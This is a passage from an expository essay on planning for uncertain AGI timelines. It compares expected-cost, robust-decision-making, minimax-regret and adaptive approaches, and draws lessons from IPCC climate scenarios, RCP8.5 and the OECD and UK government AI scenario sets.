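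$$0.9\times 240+0.1\times 80=224$$

in the futures with restrictions, and

$$0.1\times 300+0.9\times 100=120$$

in those without. A reader who compared 224 with 120 would conclude that restrictions nearly double the number of models, though they reduce it in every future. A wide distribution around each average would not reveal the mistake.

To avoid this problem, the regulator should ask what would happen if the government imposed the restrictions regardless of how fast AI was growing. Forecasters can answer by first estimating growth and then estimating the policy's effect at each growth rate. They have little data for the second step because no government can run the same years with and without export controls. Forecasters can therefore check only one of the two forecasts, with controls or without, against what happened.

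A published forecast can also prompt a policy change that makes the forecast look wrong. If the Commission reads that 306 models may qualify and raises its threshold to 10^26 FLOP, far fewer than 306 models will be regulated, and the forecast will look alarmist. The forecaster can prevent this by stating the condition, such as "if the threshold and duties remain as they are", and by also forecasting how many models will exceed 10^25 FLOP, whatever the law requires of them. Analysts could then still score the forecast after a change in the threshold if they knew how much compute developers had used, though fewer developers would have to report this under a higher threshold.

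## Planning with scenarios instead of probabilities

All the calculations so far need probabilities, but nobody can show that any one set of probabilities for advanced AI is right. Some planners therefore describe several possible futures, called scenarios, without assigning them probabilities, and look for a plan that works in most of them.

In a review of AGI forecasting published by the RAND Corporation in 2026, Sarma and colleagues recommend planning with scenarios instead of probabilities, mainly to the American government. (Language models did most of the drafting, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.) They point out that defence planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. In their view, a scenario is worth planning for if it is plausible, would have serious consequences and requires preparation, especially if nobody is preparing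 for it yet.

### Deep uncertainty

The argument is older than AI forecasting and comes largely from climate policy. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which decision-makers don't know or can't agree on how the system works, how probable its inputs are, or how to value the results.

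AGI timelines fit this definition well. Researchers disagree about how far compute limits algorithmic progress, and forecasters such as Kokotajlo and Erdil give very different dates. People who accept the same dates still disagree about how to weigh a catastrophe against years of delayed benefits. Past forecasts offer little help. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2015 analysis of 95 AI predictions in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

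Lempert and colleagues think probabilities can do harm under these conditions. A planner who trusts a poor distribution may prepare for too few futures. Officials also tend to believe the experts whose probabilities suit their values and priorities, so publishing a distribution may not settle disagreements. Scientists who see their job as reducing uncertainty may concentrate on the uncertainties they can measure best.

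These objections apply to some AI forecasts much more than others. A planner could reasonably refuse to put a probability on AGI by 2030 and still use probabilities to forecast next year's chip supply.

### Policies for any timeline

Sarma and colleagues divide policies by how much they depend on when AGI arrives. Technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, records of capability trends and forums for international coordination should be useful regardless of the date. Strict near-term safety rules make sense only if timelines are short, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if they are long. Officials who choose a policy that depends on the timeline should state which timeline they are assuming and revisit that assumption.

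They also match policies to different kinds of evidence. Security measures should respond to demonstrated capabilities, while support for research and infrastructure should continue regardless of the forecasts. Help for workers can respond to observed job losses, but retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to set up, so governments have to start before the losses appear.

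Few policies are useful on every timeline, though. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready under the shortest timelines. A testing institute that takes four years to build would be valuable if AGI arrives in 2035 but nearly worthless if it arrives in 2028. Whether to build it or fund something quicker depends on how likely the early date is.

A list of worthwhile policies also doesn't show how much to spend on each. Suppose a ministry divides $100 million between work that helps only if AGI comes early and work that helps only if it comes late, and that every doubling of either budget adds the same benefit. As with Ord's division of effort, a 70:30 split is then best only for someone who thinks early arrival has a 70% chance. Officials who choose that split are acting as if they believe this, though they may never have discussed a probability.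 A related problem, which Sarma and colleagues recognise, is that pointing to catastrophic risks can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending. Estimating how likely those risks are is one of the few ways to limit that amount.

### Robust decision making

Lempert and others developed a method called robust decision making, which brings in probabilities as late as possible. The analyst starts by testing each available strategy on a computer in many plausible futures, often thousands. The analyst then sorts the futures into those where a strategy does well and those where it does badly, works out what the bad ones have in common, and looks for a cheap way to hedge against them. Finally, the analyst calculates how probable the remaining bad futures would have to be to justify a different strategy.

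The table gives an invented example with three futures. A ministry can run a crash programme, run a steady one, or wait. Each cell shows the total cost in millions of dollars, including any damage from being unprepared. The figure in brackets is the regret, explained below.

| Programme | AGI before 2030 | AGI in the mid-2030s | AGI after 2045 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 60 (0) | 50 (30) | 50 (45) | 45 |
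| Steady | 80 (20) | 20 (0) | 20 (15) | 20 |
| Wait | 100 (40) | 40 (20) | 5 (0) | 40 |

The steady programme has the lowest expected cost unless the chance of AGI before 2030 is above 60% or the chance of AGI after 2045 is above 57%. Two officials who put the chance of AGI before 2030 at 10% and 50% could therefore agree on the steady programme, as long as neither puts the chance of AGI after 2045 above 57%. Lempert and colleagues describe a real example involving cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. The best near-term strategy depended on the chances of severe climate damage and of a highly variable climate, and hardly at all on the study's other uncertainties.

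The method works well when the thresholds are far from everyone's estimates. If a threshold falls between two officials' estimates for the early date, such as 50% and 70%, they still have to argue about probabilities, but they know which one to argue about.

Lempert and colleagues admit that their approach is subjective too. The analyst chooses the models, the range of each input and the strategies to test, and no one can include everything plausible. An analyst who leaves out AGI before 2030 has in effect given it a probability of zero. Lempert and colleagues recommend that critics ask which futures and strategies are missing.

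### Minimax regret

Some rules use no probabilities. The robust planner in the data-centre study compared plans only by how each did in its worst future. Under that rule, the best choice in this example is the crash programme, because it never costs more than 60.

Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, is usually less extreme. The regret of an option is how much more it costs than the best option in the same future:

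$$r(a,s)=c(a,s)-\min_b c(b,s)$$

Here *c*(*a*, *s*) is the cost of option *a* in future *s*. The planner finds each option's largest regret and chooses the option with the smallest one, which is the steady programme. In every future, it costs at most 20 more than the best option for that future.

Under minimax regret, a very unlikely future can change which programme the ministry should choose. Suppose the ministry adds a future in which AGI arrives within a year, which would cost 200 with the crash programme, 300 with the steady one and 320 with waiting. The steady programme's largest regret rises to 100, and the crash programme becomes the minimax regret choice, whether the new future has a chance of one in three or one in a million. If the other three futures are equally likely, a planner who minimises expected cost would switch to the crash programme only if the new future had a chance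 above about 12%. The ministry can avoid this problem by excluding futures that are too improbable, but it needs rough probabilities to decide which to exclude.

Adding an option the ministry would reject can also change which of the other options it chooses. Suppose an adviser suggests an emergency programme that costs 30 if AGI arrives before 2030 and 90 otherwise. Its largest regret is 85, so the ministry would reject it. But the steady programme's regret if AGI arrives before 2030 is now 50, because the emergency programme is much cheaper in that case. The crash programme's largest regret is still 45, so the ministry switches from the steady programme to the crash programme.

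### Plans with review points

An adaptive plan, like those EPRI tested for power stations, needs indicators that show when to take each later step. Lempert and colleagues, for example, describe a climate strategy as an initial rate of emissions cuts plus the observations that would lead a government to change it.

Sarma and colleagues want something similar for AI, with monitoring more than once a year in case capabilities advance quickly in the late 2020s. They prefer a review to an automatic trigger because officials can't foresee the right response. The drawback is that a review lets officials do nothing.

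| Method | What it uses | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | The cost of each option in each future, and a probability for each future | Doubt about the probabilities |
| Robust decision making | Costs in many futures, and the probabilities at which the choice would change | Probabilities that would not affect the choice |
| Minimax regret | The largest regret of each option | All probabilities and all smaller regrets |
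| Adaptive plan | Later choices and the indicators that would prompt them | Probabilities, unless keeping a choice open costs money |

Keeping a choice open usually costs money. Without a distribution, the planner in the four-year compute example would have known that reserving land was useful but not whether it was worth 100 or 1,000.

### How climate scientists did without probabilities

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions in the 21st century and argued that nobody could assign likelihoods to them. In its next assessment, it used these scenarios to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C over the century. The top of the previous range had been 3.5°C, and readers had no way of knowing how seriously to take the new upper figure.

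Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, called for researchers to assess how likely the outcomes were. According to the IPCC's (2007) summary of the dispute, he and others feared that people would otherwise pick scenarios arbitrarily or treat them all as equally likely. Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, replied that researchers should study all the possible outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. Emissions late in the century depend on social and economic choices that people have not yet made. The IPCC's lead authors unanimously held that no method of assigning probabilities to a 100-year climate forecast was widely enough accepted to pass review.

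Others soon supplied the missing probabilities. One team estimated a 90% interval of 1.1 to 4.5°C. Another, which treated 35 emissions scenarios as equally likely, got 1.7 to 4.9°C. Their agreement that 5.8°C was improbable would have been useful to a planner, but it is weak evidence that either was right. Because the second team weighted its scenarios equally, its interval depended on which scenarios the modellers had written.

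The history of a later scenario, RCP8.5, supports Schneider's warning. According to Carbon Brief's *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*, the creators of RCP8.5 meant it to represent the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy. They attached no likelihood to it and didn't intend it as the expected course, but many researchers and journalists presented it as "business as usual". Schneider himself had described an earlier fossil-intensive scenario that way in his 2009 essay *The worst-case scenario*.

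In April 2026 Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, replaced the scenarios that climate modellers use. They judged that emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 had become implausible, partly because of trends in renewable energy costs. Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, quote President Trump's response that the UN's projections had been "WRONG!" RCP8.5 was publicly treated as a failed prediction, although its creators had never offered it as one. The World Climate Research Programme notes in *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 under the new highest scenario.

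Official probabilities might also have been wrong, because experts in 2001 could easily have failed to predict the fall in the cost of solar power. But the IPCC could have given some guidance on likelihood without publishing a full probability distribution. It cites a 2004 argument that a scenario, taken as representative of many similar ones, can be judged more or less likely than another. Even a prominent note that RCP8.5 was near the top of the range and assumed no climate policy would have made that scenario harder to treat as the expected future.

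### Do better timelines change a sound plan?

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think people spend far too much time on timelines. They argue that the risk has been unacceptable for years, and that a plan that changes with every new forecast is too fragile. They think a pause would be worthwhile whether AGI is two years away or ten.

Cook's model of safety funding partly supports them, since small changes in the funder's beliefs barely affected the plan's value, although reversing a mistaken belief had a larger effect. Sarma and colleagues call the difference between AGI in 2027 and 2030 operationally minor. That may be true of a broad national strategy, but the difference matters to someone considering a two-year degree, or to a ministry whose testing laboratory will take a year to set up.

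The campaigners also complain that people abandon good projects because the benefits would peak after the median date for AGI. This is a fair criticism of planning around one date, but Ord avoids that mistake by using a distribution when he discusses the five-year book.

Even the case for a pause depends partly on timelines. If dangerous systems are 20 years away, pausing now delays useful technology and may use up political support before it is most needed. Many officials aren't yet convinced that the danger is near, and a careful forecast may persuade them to consider a plan that campaigners already think is obvious.

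### Ranges of probabilities

A planner who distrusts a single probability can use a range of them, which theorists call imprecise probabilities. If forecasters put the chance of AGI before 2030 between 10% and 27%, the steady programme in the example has a lower expected cost than the crash programme throughout that range, so the planner doesn't need to settle on a single figure to choose between them.

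A range from 35% to 65% is harder to use because the better choice changes at 60%. The expected cost of the crash programme is then between 53.5 and 56.5, and that of the steady one between 41 and 59. Maximin expected utility, a common rule, judges each option by the least favourable probability in the range, so it favours the crash programme. Minimax regret favours the steady programme, which is at most 2.5 worse than the crash programme, while the crash programme could be 12.5 worse than the steady one. The IPCC also describes theories under which two such options are incomparable, which represents the planner's doubt faithfully but leaves the choice open.

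Sarma, Hedayati and Kay give three reasons why a planner might not want to average the forecasts. Averaging treats disagreement between forecasters like ordinary chance, and it leaves out people's dislike of unknown odds. It also depends on how many forecasts exist, so five from the same school of thought would count five times. In their alpaca game, participants typically put about three-quarters of the weight on the worst forecast. A planner who did the same here would narrowly choose the steady programme, at 54.5 against 55.75.

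The economist Charles Manski argues for ranges more broadly. In a 2011 paper he used the phrase "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on assumptions few people have reason to believe. One of his examples is the Congressional Budget Office's forecast, given without a range, that the American health reforms of 2010 would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. Manski recommends starting with credible assumptions and reporting the range that follows from them. Stronger assumptions narrow the range but make it less credible.

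His criticism applies to precise probabilities as well as to precise dates. The AI Futures Project's November forecast, for example, used a single figure for how much AI had sped up research. Repeating the calculation across METR's whole interval would have produced a range of probabilities. But forecasters also have to justify the ends of a range, and a range from 1% to 99% would rarely help anyone make a decision.

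### How governments present the future of AI

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published the most widely used set of official AI scenarios in February 2026. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, describe four:

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, with substantial human support |
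| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take people hours or days |
| Progress continues | Many professional digital tasks that take people up to a month |
| Progress accelerates | Cognitive work at or above human level, with broad goals of its own |

Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to their four scenarios, and the International AI Safety Report (2026) adopts all four as plausible. Yet the experts they asked expected outcomes that matched the two middle scenarios. The experts had little confidence in these expectations and thought a wide range of outcomes possible, but their answers are still a rough judgement of likelihood. The executive summary leaves this judgement out, which makes the four scenarios look equally likely.

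The British government's scenarios also come without probabilities. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the Government Office for Science, has two scenarios in which progress slows, two in which it continues and one in which it takes off. The number of scenarios is not a measure of likelihood, so having one take-off scenario out of five does not mean that a take-off has a 20% chance. For the original set in 2023, analysts combined the two extremes of each of five uncertainties into 32 possible futures and kept 13 that made sense. Experts then voted for the five that were most diverse and informative.

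Departments use the scenarios to test whether a policy would work in different futures, which doesn't require probabilities. GO-Science also wants them to be a shared baseline for long-term planning, which is more difficult without probabilities. One department could prepare mainly for slow progress and another for a take-off, and both would be using the baseline correctly. The scenarios assume that the British government does nothing new, as the emissions scenario RCP8.5 assumed no climate policy. That makes them suitable for testing policies but easy to mistake for forecasts.

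Scenarios without probabilities are also hard to update. The OECD's evidence ends in October 2025. In its stalled scenario, AI reaches its limits after 2025 and capabilities are largely unchanged in 2030. Hobbs and colleagues recorded a score of 20% on FrontierMath in 2025, and by September 2026 AI had reached 94%. A stall could still begin in 2027, but at a much higher level than they describe. The AI Futures Project now sees a substantial chance of something close to the OECD's fastest scenario before 2028. An official who still relies on the February paper has no stated probabilities to revise in response, because it presents four plausible scenarios without saying how likely each one is.
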